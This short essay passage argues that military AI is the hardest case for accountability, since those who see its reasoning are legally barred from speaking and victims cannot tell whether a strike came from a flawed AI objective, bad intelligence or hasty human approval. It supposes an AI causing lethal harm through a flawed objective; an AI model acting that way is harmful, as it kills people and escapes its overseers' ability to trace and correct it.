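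Armed forces are the hardest case for both reasons. The people who see a military AI's reasoning are usually legally barred from discussing it, and the people it harms may know only that a missile hit their street. Even honest investigators could have trouble telling whether the cause was a flaw in the AI's objective, faulty intelligence reports or an officer who approved the strike too quickly.
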